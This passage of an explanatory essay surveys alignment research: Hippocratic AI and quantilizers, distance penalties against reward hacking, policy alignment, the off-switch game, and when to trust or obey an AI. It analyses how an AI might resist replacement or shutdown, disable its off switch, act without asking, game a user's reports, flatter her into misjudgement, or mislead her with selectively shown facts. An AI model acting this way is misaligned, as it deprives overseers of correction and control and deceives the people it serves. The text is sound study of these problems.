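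Kosoy also connects the principle with corrigibility, which usually means that an AI doesn't resist changes by its designers. The designers may want to change the AI because they made mistakes when they built it. But if a mistake could have made its goals wrong, it could also have made the AI resist changes, so we have to assume that some part of the design is sound. For a Hippocratic AI, that part is its information about the user's policy and preferences, which can be incomplete but must be reliable.

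Suppose the designers then want to replace the AI with a better one. To resist, the AI would need to be highly confident that resisting was harmless, and it couldn't be if the replacement was an improvement. If it also follows Kosoy's method for staying within the limit, it would need a way of resisting that stayed close to what the user might do herself and ended with a favourable report from her. Kosoy thinks such a strategy is quite unlikely to exist.

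### Choosing among things she might do

Kosoy's method uses a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of actions, keeps the best-scoring fraction φ, and picks from it at random, whereas a maximizer takes the action with the highest score. Here the baseline is the person's own policy, and the score is the report the AI expects from her afterwards.

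For the programmer, the AI ranks switching off the error messages first, which she does 1% of the time, then writing tests (20%) and fixing faults (79%). If φ is 21%, the AI keeps the first two actions and chooses between them in the same proportion as she does. It therefore writes tests 95.2% of the time and switches off the messages 4.8% of the time, which gives her a 67.6% chance of passing. The AI never deletes the program, because that action is not part of her policy.

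The fraction φ must be neither too large nor too small. If φ is 50%, the AI still fixes faults more than half the time, and her chance is 57.4%. If φ is below about 3%, the AI switches off the messages so often that she would do better alone, and at 1% it always switches them off.

Byrnes describes a simpler scheme in which the AI draws n actions from its model of her policy and takes the one with the highest predicted report. It switches off the messages if any of the n draws is that action, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It fixes faults only if all n draws are fixing faults, which has probability 0.79ⁿ. Otherwise it writes tests. Her true chance of success is therefore

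0.2 + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.2 × 0.79ⁿ.

| Draws from her policy | Fixes faults | Writes tests | Switches off messages | Average report afterwards | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as her policy) | 79% | 20% | 1% | 54.5% | 53.7% |
| 5 | 30.8% | 64.3% | 4.9% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 81.0% | 9.6% | 70.5% | 63.3% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 80.9% | 18.2% | 74.4% | 60.7% |
| 40 | Under 0.1% | 66.9% | 33.1% | 78.3% | 53.4% |
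| 100 | Under 0.1% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 85.8% | 38.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 20% |

The true chance is highest with 10 draws. With 40 or more, it is lower than if the AI had left her alone. But her average report keeps rising as the number of draws increases, so an AI that looked only at reports would have no reason to stop at 10. It needs some other way to decide how many draws to select from.

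### Limiting the chance of corruption

Suppose the person has probability ε of corrupting herself if she acts alone. In the worst case, every corrupting action scores higher than everything else, so all of them are in the fraction φ that the quantilizer keeps. The quantilizer then divides the probabilities in that fraction by φ so that they add to 1. The chance of corruption is therefore at most ε/φ.

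The programmer's case is the worst one because the distorting action has the highest score. With ε at 1% and φ at 21%, the limit is 4.8%, which is exactly how often the AI switches off the messages. With n draws, the limit is nε. Safety requires φ to be much larger than ε, and Kosoy says a factor of two would not be enough.

The AI may not know which actions corrupt her, but it can use her report of how likely she is to fail soon to find ε. Corruption counts as failure, so a calibrated person who reports a 1% chance of failing in the next hour has at most a 1% chance of corrupting herself in that hour. She needn't know how the corruption would happen or notice when it does, but her estimate beforehand has to allow for it.

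The AI can now check whether selecting is worth the risk. If her reports are accurate whenever she is uncorrupted, her true chance of success is at least

(average predicted report) − ε/φ.

The subtraction covers the worst case, in which every corrupted report is 100% even though the task has failed. With φ at 21%, the average predicted report is 71.2%, so her true chance is at least 71.2 − 4.8 = 66.4%. That is well above 53.7%, so the AI can act without knowing what is wrong with switching off the messages.

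If she could say only that ε was below 5%, the same calculation would guarantee just 47.4%, and no other choice of φ would guarantee an improvement. The AI should then let her decide. With these numbers, ε has to be below about 3.7% for the AI to act.

### Why hard tasks need short manoeuvres

People mostly want help with tasks they would probably fail at, and the limit on corruption doesn't work for these tasks. Suppose a researcher has a 1% chance of solving a problem this year, and a 5% chance of convincing herself of a false solution and reporting complete success. If an AI ranked the ways her year could go by what she would report in December and selected the top 5%, it could end up with only the false solutions. Her estimates don't help, because she reports a 99% chance of failure and the AI can't tell how much of that 99% is corruption.

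Byrnes's first summary of the proposal used the chance of eventual success in this way. Kosoy replied that the method also has to use time, because people who expect to fail eventually seldom expect to fail soon. The method, called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, therefore needs the person to report her chances of success and failure by various future dates. In Byrnes's example, she might give herself a 0.01% chance of succeeding in the next hour, a 0.01% chance of failing and a 99.98% chance of still being at work, and then make the same kinds of estimates for the next eight hours and the next month.

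The AI then works in short manoeuvres.

1. It uses her reported chance of failing soon as an upper limit on the chance of corruption.
2. It considers plans in which it acts for a short time, doing things she might have done herself, and then hands back control.
3. It looks for a fraction φ that guarantees an improvement. If there isn't one, it lets her act.
4. At the end of the manoeuvre she gives a new timeline. If she still doesn't expect to fail soon, the AI can begin another.

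If her report has improved by the end, the improvement is probably real, because her judgement is very unlikely to have been corrupted in such a short time. She also judges the situation she is actually in, so the AI doesn't have to predict her opinion a year ahead.

For example, suppose she starts with a 10% chance of success, and her chance of corruption is at most 0.01% each week. If the AI selects from the best tenth of the weeks she might have, the chance of corruption is at most 0.1% a week. If each of these weeks raises her report by 2 points on average, she reports 50% on average after 20 weeks. The total chance of corruption is then at most 2%, so her true chance of success is at least 48% on average. Without help, her chance of having 20 such weeks in a row would be one in 10²⁰.

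The guarantee does not cover corruption that builds up slowly. If a little flattery each week made her slightly too hopeful, she might be badly misled by the twentieth week without having expected to fail in any week. She could protect herself only if her weekly estimates accounted for this gradual loss of judgement, which would be hard to do.

Kosoy presented the method as evidence that a useful Hippocratic AI is possible and did not claim it was the best design. Kosoy later added that the original version was not completely right and linked to a better one, so there is reason to be cautious about the original guarantee.

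### Selecting many times in a row

A commenter on the proposal worried that many small selections could add up to a large one. Suppose a powerful AI wants to turn off the stars, which people would find frightening. It could choose ordinary-looking actions that each bring the goal slightly closer, until people no longer object.

If φ is 20%, each selection can make an action up to five times as likely. Over ten steps, a sequence of actions can become up to 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, times as likely. A sequence the person would otherwise follow once in 10 million attempts could become almost certain.

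Kosoy replied that in timeline-driven learning, each manoeuvre aims only at the report the user will give when it ends, so the AI doesn't plan towards a distant goal. If an action helped to turn off the stars but didn't improve her next report, the AI would have no reason to prefer it. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that the method then depends heavily on her reports.

### When her own estimates are wrong

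Even a modest error in those reports can make the guarantee worthless. Suppose the programmer says her chance of corruption is at most 0.1%, when it is really 1%. The AI again looks for the fraction φ with the best guaranteed result. With φ at 1%, the predicted report is 95% and the supposed limit on corruption is 0.1%/1%, or 10%, so the AI calculates a guarantee of 95% − 10% = 85%. But that 1% of her policy consists entirely of switching off the error messages, and her true chance is 20%.

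With the correct figure of 1%, the AI would have chosen a φ of 21% and her chance would have been 67.6%. In this example the change comes when she understates the risk by more than a factor of four. People would need to estimate rare dangers well, including some that affect their own judgement, and keep doing so in the new situations the AI leads them into.

The AI also needs a good model of her policy, but that model is least accurate for the rare actions that a quantilizer makes more common. If the AI estimates that she switches off the messages 5% of the time, and that action is among its best 21%, it will switch them off nearly a quarter of the time.

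A developer can respond by adding a safety margin. If the AI assumes the risk is ten times what she reports, a tenfold error does no harm. But the AI will also help less often. A programmer who correctly reported a 1% risk would get no help, because the AI would treat it as 10%.

### Moves that look bad to people

An AI that relies on human judgement at every step will miss good actions that people misjudge, such as AlphaGo's move 37. The commenter who worried about repeated selection also pointed to chess programs, which beat people partly by playing moves that many players think are mistakes.

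The commenter thought that a program limited to moves people recognized as good could still outplay them. But the players might think a move was good for the wrong reason, and then be pleasantly surprised, again and again, by things they had failed to understand. These surprises are harmless in chess. The commenter worried that with a far more capable AI, many of the actions that looked good to people would also have effects they hadn't foreseen.

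In Kosoy's chess example of short manoeuvres, the AI would repeatedly look for a few moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would need luck to reach on her own. The AI would play much better than she does, but worse than a program that simply tried to win.

### The cost of staying within the limit

A Hippocratic AI may therefore do worse than an unrestricted one. The difference is small for the programmer, since quantilizing gives her 67.6% and the best action gives 70%. It is larger when success requires something she would almost never do. Even if every keystroke is possible for her, most long sequences of keystrokes are so unlikely that the AI will never type them. If she wouldn't invent a new algorithm in a million attempts, an AI that selects from the best tenth of her policy won't invent it in one step.

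Kosoy accepted this limit for the sake of safety, but noted that the principle does not require quantilizing. An AI that could assume the person was roughly rational might find a better way to satisfy it. Kosoy also thought that the play in the chess example might be good enough. That depends on how much competition there is. Someone who wants help with a program can accept a slower assistant more easily than someone who needs a defence against an unrestricted AI.

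Byrnes had a different objection. The quantilizer would be safe if its predictions were accurate, but developers would first have to make a safe predictor. To predict how a researcher will judge a new idea, the AI has to work out the idea and its consequences before she does. Byrnes doubts that an AI can do this just by updating the probabilities of hypotheses. He expects it to need something closer to trial and error in its own thinking, with rewards for useful thoughts. He thinks such an AI could develop goals of its own, and might then try to prevent people from switching it off.

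### Measuring the distance from a baseline

Developers already keep language models close to a baseline during reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained model departs from the original. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

ln(new probability / baseline probability)

over the actions that the new policy takes. Other measures treat rare actions differently, and this can decide whether the penalty prevents corruption.

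*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where a reward is a good guide under a baseline policy, but an AI that maximizes it does worse than the baseline by the true reward. The programmer's reports fit this definition. Under her own policy, the correlation between what she reports after an action and her true chance is about 0.64, but maximizing the reports lowers her chance to 20%.

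Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan show that a penalty for leaving the baseline can prevent this, and their theory favours a measure called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For a single decision it is

Σₐ q(a)²/p(a) − 1,

where p(a) is her probability of taking action a and q(a) is the AI's. The measure rises steeply when the AI often does something she rarely does.

| What the AI always does | KL divergence from her policy | χ² divergence from her policy |
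|---|---|---|
| Write tests | 1.6 | 4 |
| Switch off the error messages | 4.6 | 99 |

Switching off the messages is less than three times as far from her policy as writing tests by the KL measure, but about 25 times as far by the χ² measure. If the AI maximizes her average report minus a KL penalty, the best it can do for her is 55.6%, at any penalty strength. With a χ² penalty, it can reach 64.9%. These figures apply only to this example, but in the paper, χ² also worked better in four more realistic settings, including RLHF.

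For tasks with many steps, the paper compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. It doesn't compare their actions one at a time, because small differences in action can lead to very different situations. For example, a driver who turns the wheel slightly more than usual at every moment soon leaves the road.

All these methods assume the AI has a good model of the baseline. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows why a KL penalty may fail when the baseline is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A sensible predictor is uncertain, especially in new situations, so it gives some probability to many things the person would never do.

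Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that, from now on, the programmer will do whatever makes her reports highest. An AI that behaves this way forever has a total KL divergence from the prediction of at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9. Over 1,000 decisions, that averages less than 0.007 per decision. The penalty therefore hardly discourages the AI from behaving this way, even though the programmer never would.

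Cohen, Hutter and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem may matter in practice, though they considered current systems too weak to show the full failure. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* does this by giving each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the person assigns to it. If one model gives a 3% probability that the programmer switches off the error messages and another gives 0.1%, the imitator uses 0.1%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks her what to do.

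## Whose predictions should decide when the AI and the person disagree

Even if the AI knows what the programmer wants and nothing has distorted her reports, the two can still disagree about what will happen. Before she starts work, she gives herself a 56% chance of passing the review if she fixes faults as they turn up and a 46% chance if she writes tests first. The AI puts these chances at 50% and 70%. To get the program through the review, she would therefore choose to fix faults as they turn up, while the AI would choose to write tests first.

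An AI that uses value learning combines the person's values with its own beliefs, so it writes tests. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Demski argues for an AI that does what she would want given her own beliefs. That AI fixes faults unless she has some reason to trust its forecast more than her own.

### Her values, but whose beliefs?

Both approaches choose the action a with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s | a) U(s),

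where s is one way the world might turn out, U(s) is how much she values it, and P(s | a) is its probability if the AI takes action a. In value learning P is the AI's probability, and in policy alignment it is hers. Policy alignment has the practical advantage that the AI doesn't need to separate her beliefs from her values, which it can't do from her choices alone. It only needs to know how she would rank its actions.

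Demski describes a plan that the AI expects to have many good consequences and people expect to have many bad ones. The AI has to decide immediately, so nobody can test who is right. A value-learning AI would carry out the plan. A policy-aligned AI wouldn't, and Demski thinks it would be right not to. He accepts that a value-learning AI might take precautions against reaching this point, since people want a say in big decisions about their future, but it would still go ahead if it got there.

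The two approaches also differ when people try to stop an AI. A value-learning AI that is confident in its plan can treat their opposition as a mistake and resist, while an equally confident policy-aligned AI can let them stop it because it thinks they would want it to. Demski doesn't claim that a policy-aligned AI would always do this, since that depends on what it concludes they want.

A policy-aligned AI also needs beliefs of its own, if only to estimate hers, and it will do things she doesn't want if it estimates them badly. But if it knows she would strongly object to a plan, it won't carry the plan out, however well it expects the plan to go. The drawback is that her mistakes can hold the AI back, much as an advisor's mistakes can hold back Kosoy's AI when the advisor has only beliefs.

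### The winning lottery ticket

A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI that has worked out the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if the person doesn't know this and would rather keep her money. Explaining first would be better, but the commenter assumed that the AI couldn't, perhaps because it had found the numbers with a very complex simulation of the world.

Demski answered that it depends on how well calibrated she thinks the AI is. If she thinks its beliefs about lottery tickets are unreliable, she has no reason to want it to buy one. If she thinks they are calibrated, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets when the AI is confident, and a policy-aligned AI will buy this one.

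How much she has to trust the AI depends on the stakes. If a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, she should want the AI to buy it if she thinks such claims are right even once in 500,000 times. Demski's plan requires more trust. If its failure would be as bad as its success would be good, she has to think the AI is right more than half the time in disagreements of this kind. If failure would be 99 times as bad, that rises to more than 99% of the time.

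Another commenter asked how the AI should describe its action when it works out what she would think of it. She would be delighted if it bought "the winning ticket", but if the same ticket were described by its number, she would think it had almost no chance of winning. If the AI may use the first description, it could presumably also describe any action as "the right thing to do". It would then be following its own beliefs again, which policy alignment was meant to prevent.

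Demski replied that he would try to write a proof that the AI could do what he had in mind. His definition contains part of an answer, because it uses her probabilities given that the AI chooses this action after seeing its evidence. Its choice of a particular number is therefore evidence to her that the number will win, provided she believes that the AI buys tickets only when it has calculated the result.

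Some commenters thought the proposal wasted the AI's intelligence. One wanted an AI to achieve good results in ways people couldn't foresee, rather than follow their guesses about which actions were desirable. Demski replied that a policy-aligned AI could still search through far more plans than a person can, while judging them by her beliefs. If she trusts another forecasting method more than her own judgement, the AI can use it because she would want it to, though she may be wrong about which methods to trust.

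The commenter who raised the lottery example would be happy with an AI that had perfect beliefs and knew exactly what people valued, even if it couldn't justify its beliefs. But the commenter didn't think this was a practical aim. Demski objects that people would have no reason to trust such an AI, and might reasonably decide that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. He would call it aligned only if it could explain, in a way people understood, why its beliefs had to be right.

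### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the opposite question, which is when an AI that aims to do what is best for a person should trust her decision more than its own. In the paper, the AI is unsure how much an action is worth to her. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for her to approve it or switch the AI off.

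Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Deferring to someone who always decides correctly is worth 0.8, because she approves the good actions and blocks the bad ones. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.8(1 − e) − 0.2e = 0.8 − e.

The AI should therefore defer only if e is below 0.2. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.98 and deferring is worth 0.99 − e, so the limit on e falls to 0.01. As the AI becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer to the same person, even if its confidence is unjustified.

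The limit is higher when a bad action does more harm than a good one does good.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Loss if it is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 − e | 20% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 − e | 1% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.89 | 0.99 − 1.09e | 9% |
| 99% | 100 | −0.01 | 0.99 − 1.99e | 50% |

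In the last row, the AI does better by switching itself off than by acting without asking, so deferring is the best option if it is worth more than 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person. It gains if it thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad, but the gain shrinks quickly as the AI becomes more certain. If its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, deferring is worth 0.083 more than acting. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the gain is only 0.004.

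An AI that is completely certain of the action's value has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. The value of deferring is then a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't be higher than the better of the two. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) derives the same result in a different model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the AI might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's best choice depends on only five statistics.

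Sometimes an AI shouldn't defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Developers could make an AI defer more often by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful. In the paper's simulations, this loss was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from.

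### When each knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows how much the action is worth to her. The programmer doesn't, because her forecast for tests is 24 points too low. If the AI proposes writing tests, she will refuse, and the AI can't learn from her refusal whether tests work. But she may have a good reason to refuse if she knows which colleague will review the program and the AI doesn't, as in the earlier story about the two reviewers.

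In both cases, she has about a 54% chance of passing if the AI leaves the decision to her. If the AI always writes tests, her chance is 70% if she is mistaken about them and 42% if she knows about the reviewers. The AI should therefore let her decide if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that she knows about the reviewers. Even if the AI knows that her forecasts are usually worse than its own, it still has to consider why she disagrees this time.

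*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where the person and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values.

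| Her system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best response is to approve the code only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy the AI sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and its objective is the same as hers.

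Garber and colleagues prove that if either the AI or the person knows everything the other knows, that one can make every decision without any loss. Even so, an AI can defer less when the person learns more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks if the person knows only the first digit of her version. If she knows the full version number, the AI runs one type of code without asking. The average value still rises from 1 to 1.33, because she can make better use of the questions the AI does ask.

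The best policy in these games is the one that scores highest on the measure the AI has. Garber and colleagues point out that this measure may leave out things the person cares about, such as keeping the ability to switch the AI off. If so, the highest-scoring policy could be worse for her than one that defers more.

### Why an AI might not wait for an answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the original result relies on strong assumptions even when the person is rational. In that result, the AI defers because the person's decision gives it information. By Good's theorem (1967), free information never makes a decision worse on average, but the theorem applies only to an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly.

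Developers might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome. Such an AI sometimes has reason to avoid information, because the information might mislead it. Perfect updating is also too hard to compute in general. Neth argues that a sophisticated AI would know its updating might go wrong, and that any chance of error means it should refuse free information in some situations.

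The AI may also misunderstand her answer. Neth uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI can book an expensive hotel for someone or ask her first. Suppose the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the AI asks, there is a 90% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

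If the AI mishears her with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m, so booking at once is better when m is more than about 1.2%. If the value is instead between −40 and 60, asking is worth 18 − 26m and booking at once is worth 10, so the AI should ask unless m is more than about 31%. A small risk of mishearing therefore matters most when the AI is already confident.

Another condition is that the AI can't get the same information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses it. If there is another source, the AI might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself whether to act.

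Developers could instead train an AI to defer by rewarding it for doing so and penalizing it for avoiding shutdown. According to *The Veto Variable*, Christiano argues that this could produce a stable habit of accepting correction. The paper leaves open whether the habit would persist in situations unlike those in training.

### Obedience when the AI's model is wrong

An AI may also wrongly think it knows what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does what seems best for her. If the second robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of its evidence, it does at least as well as the first on average. As it learns more, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for her. It has more to gain from disobeying someone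 who often gives bad orders, but it takes longer to learn what such a person wants.

These results change when the AI's model leaves out something the programmer cares about. Suppose she tells the AI to rewrite working code because her colleagues find it hard to read. If the model includes only whether the program passes its review, the order looks like a mistake to the AI. More orders like it might only convince the AI that she is unreliable.

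In simulations where a person cared about ten features of each action, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that developers should err toward including too many features rather than too few.

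They also suggest a way for a robot to find out that its model is missing something.

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each order, it finds the preferences that would best explain that order alone, and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. With the right model and the estimation method the researchers recommend, this should nearly always be so.
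3. If the two often differ, its model is probably missing something, and it continues to obey. Otherwise, it starts to act on what it has inferred.

For example, if a model assumes that the programmer wants either as much testing as possible or as little as possible, it can't explain an order for a moderate amount. In the simulations, this check improved the robot's performance when features were missing and made no difference when none were.

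The check detects only errors in the AI's model of what she wants. If the AI knows her values but is wrong about the effects of tests, her orders may make sense to it and still seem mistaken. Milli and colleagues think developers should eventually build robots that decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

### Showing the person the evidence

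If the AI can show the programmer what it knows, they may stop disagreeing. In the file-deletion game, if the AI tells her which type of code it has, the average value rises from 1.75 to 2, and she can then make every decision herself. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

Partial communication doesn't have the same guarantee. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one more possible message changes the AI's best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. They also consider a person who doesn't ask herself why the AI consulted her. Giving such a person more information can lead to worse results, so an AI might have reason to keep her less informed.

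The programmer can check much of the AI's evidence against her own records. But if she held her original forecasts as firmly as in the earlier example, then even after 100 weeks of results she would still slightly prefer fixing faults. So she and the AI could disagree despite seeing the same honest evidence, and a policy-aligned AI would keep fixing faults.

The commenter who raised the lottery example also worried that an explanation could be a form of manipulation. A policy-aligned AI does what the person would want given her beliefs, so if it can change her beliefs, it can change what it is supposed to do. It could mislead her using only true facts, for instance by showing her only the successful projects. This is harder if she can see the whole record and choose what to look at.

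### Asking first and waiting

Another commenter on Demski's post suggested that the AI use its own beliefs but ask for clarification when its choice differs too much from what the person would approve. The AI could then correct small mistakes without interrupting her, but would still consult her about the largest disagreements.

The off-switch game, however, leaves out the burden of asking. Garber and colleagues cite Freedman and Gleave (2022), who show that the game's main results hold only if asking is no burden. If the AI is 99% sure that an action is worth +1 rather than −1, deferring to a perfect judge raises the expected value by only 0.01, so asking isn't worthwhile if its burden is greater than that. Asking also doesn't help if the person's answer only repeats the belief that caused the disagreement.

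If the decision can wait, the AI may be able to test who is right. Suppose a plan is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't. The AI thinks it has a 90% chance of working, and the person thinks it has a 20% chance. A trial reduces the payoff by c and will show whether the plan works before anyone has to commit to it.

| Option | Value by the AI's beliefs | Value by her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan now | 0.8 | −0.6 |
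| Drop the plan | 0 | 0 |
| Run the trial, then decide | 0.9 − c | 0.2 − c |

If c is less than 0.1, the trial is the best option under both the AI's beliefs and the person's, so value learning and policy alignment both recommend it, even though the AI and the person strongly disagree about the plan. If c is between 0.1 and 0.2, she still prefers the trial, but the AI would rather act at once. If c is above 0.2, she would drop the plan. Demski's example is hard partly because it assumes there is no time for a trial.

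The programmer can check her forecast by writing tests more often, at the risk of failing a few reviews. An irreversible action is harder to try out, because taking it once may do all the damage. Waiting may still help if evidence arrives from another source.

### Checking the AI's record

Demski's answer to the lottery example requires the person to have some reason to think the AI is calibrated. She could get that reason by recording the AI's forecasts and her own before each decision and comparing them with the results. A general impression of which forecasts are better may not be enough, since Ellis and Huang's participants did no better than chance at choosing the AI that served them better.

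Each project with tests gives the programmer some evidence about whose forecast is right. A pass is about 1.5 times as likely (0.70/0.46) if the AI's forecast is right as if hers is, and a failure is about 0.56 times as likely (0.30/0.54). If she passes 14 of 20 reviews, multiplying the ratios for all 20 shows that this result is about 10 times as likely if the AI's forecast is right. If she started by thinking her forecast was five times as likely to be right as the AI's, she should now think the AI's is about twice as likely to be right as hers.

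This record covers only projects where she chose to write tests, so it has the same weakness as the AI's record in the story about the two reviewers. To know whether to let the AI take over, she needs a record of what happens when it does.

She also needs a record of how well the AI has made the same kind of forecast as the one they disagree about. An AI that predicts her weekly reviews well may be poorly calibrated about lottery tickets or about a plan that people can try only once. A long record is especially important when an error would be serious. As with her own record of never deleting the program, 300 predictions without an error would show only that the AI is wrong less than about 1% of the time.

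### Relying on an AI with different values

The cases so far assume that the AI knows and shares the person's values, but people often rely on others who don't entirely share theirs. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the example of a financial adviser whose fees a client would rather not pay. They study when a person should delegate a decision to an AI. The answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how close its values are to the person's, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it.

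A person willing to let the AI make every possible decision must have total trust in it, a condition from Dorst and colleagues (2021). This means that for every quantity and every number t, if she learns that the AI expects the quantity to be at least t, she must then expect it to be at least t too. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if the AI may also have different values from hers, she would let it make every decision only if learning its beliefs and values would lead her to share its preferences between actions. Few people could reasonably trust an AI this much.

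She needs much less trust to let the AI make one kind of decision. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and is deciding whether to take a bet that costs x and returns 1 if it rains. The AI predicts a 60% chance of rain on days when it will certainly rain and a 40% chance on days when it certainly won't. It is badly underconfident, but whatever the bet costs, she does at least as well on average by letting the AI decide as by deciding herself. If the bet costs 0.5, she gains nothing on average by deciding herself, while the AI takes the bet only on rainy days and gains her 0.25 on average.

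An AI's other aims can do more harm than its extra knowledge does good. In another example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She would always open it, for an average of 2. Bob first learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he decided for Alice using her values, she would get 2.33 on average. But opening the box is also worth an extra +4 or −3 to Bob, with equal probability, and this affects his choice. Alice would then average only 1.92, less than the 2 she gets without him, so she should decide for herself.

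An AI's wider reach can also outweigh a difference in values. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can also open two good boxes that Alice can't. If each faces a random box from those they can open, she earns 0.67 on average and he would earn 1.9 for her. She should let him choose even if he keeps up to 1.23 for himself. But wider reach can also give an AI much worse options, and it may face situations that the person would never have got into.

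An AI that shares a keyboard with the programmer can press the same keys as she can. But it may type long programs that she would never have thought of, so it can produce both better and worse results than she would.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn by experience when to rely on an AI. She would sometimes decide for herself and sometimes let the AI decide, and gradually come to favor whichever worked better. In their preliminary simulations, this approach converged on the better choice. They acknowledge that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because people can't learn by trial and error from a decision they can make only once.
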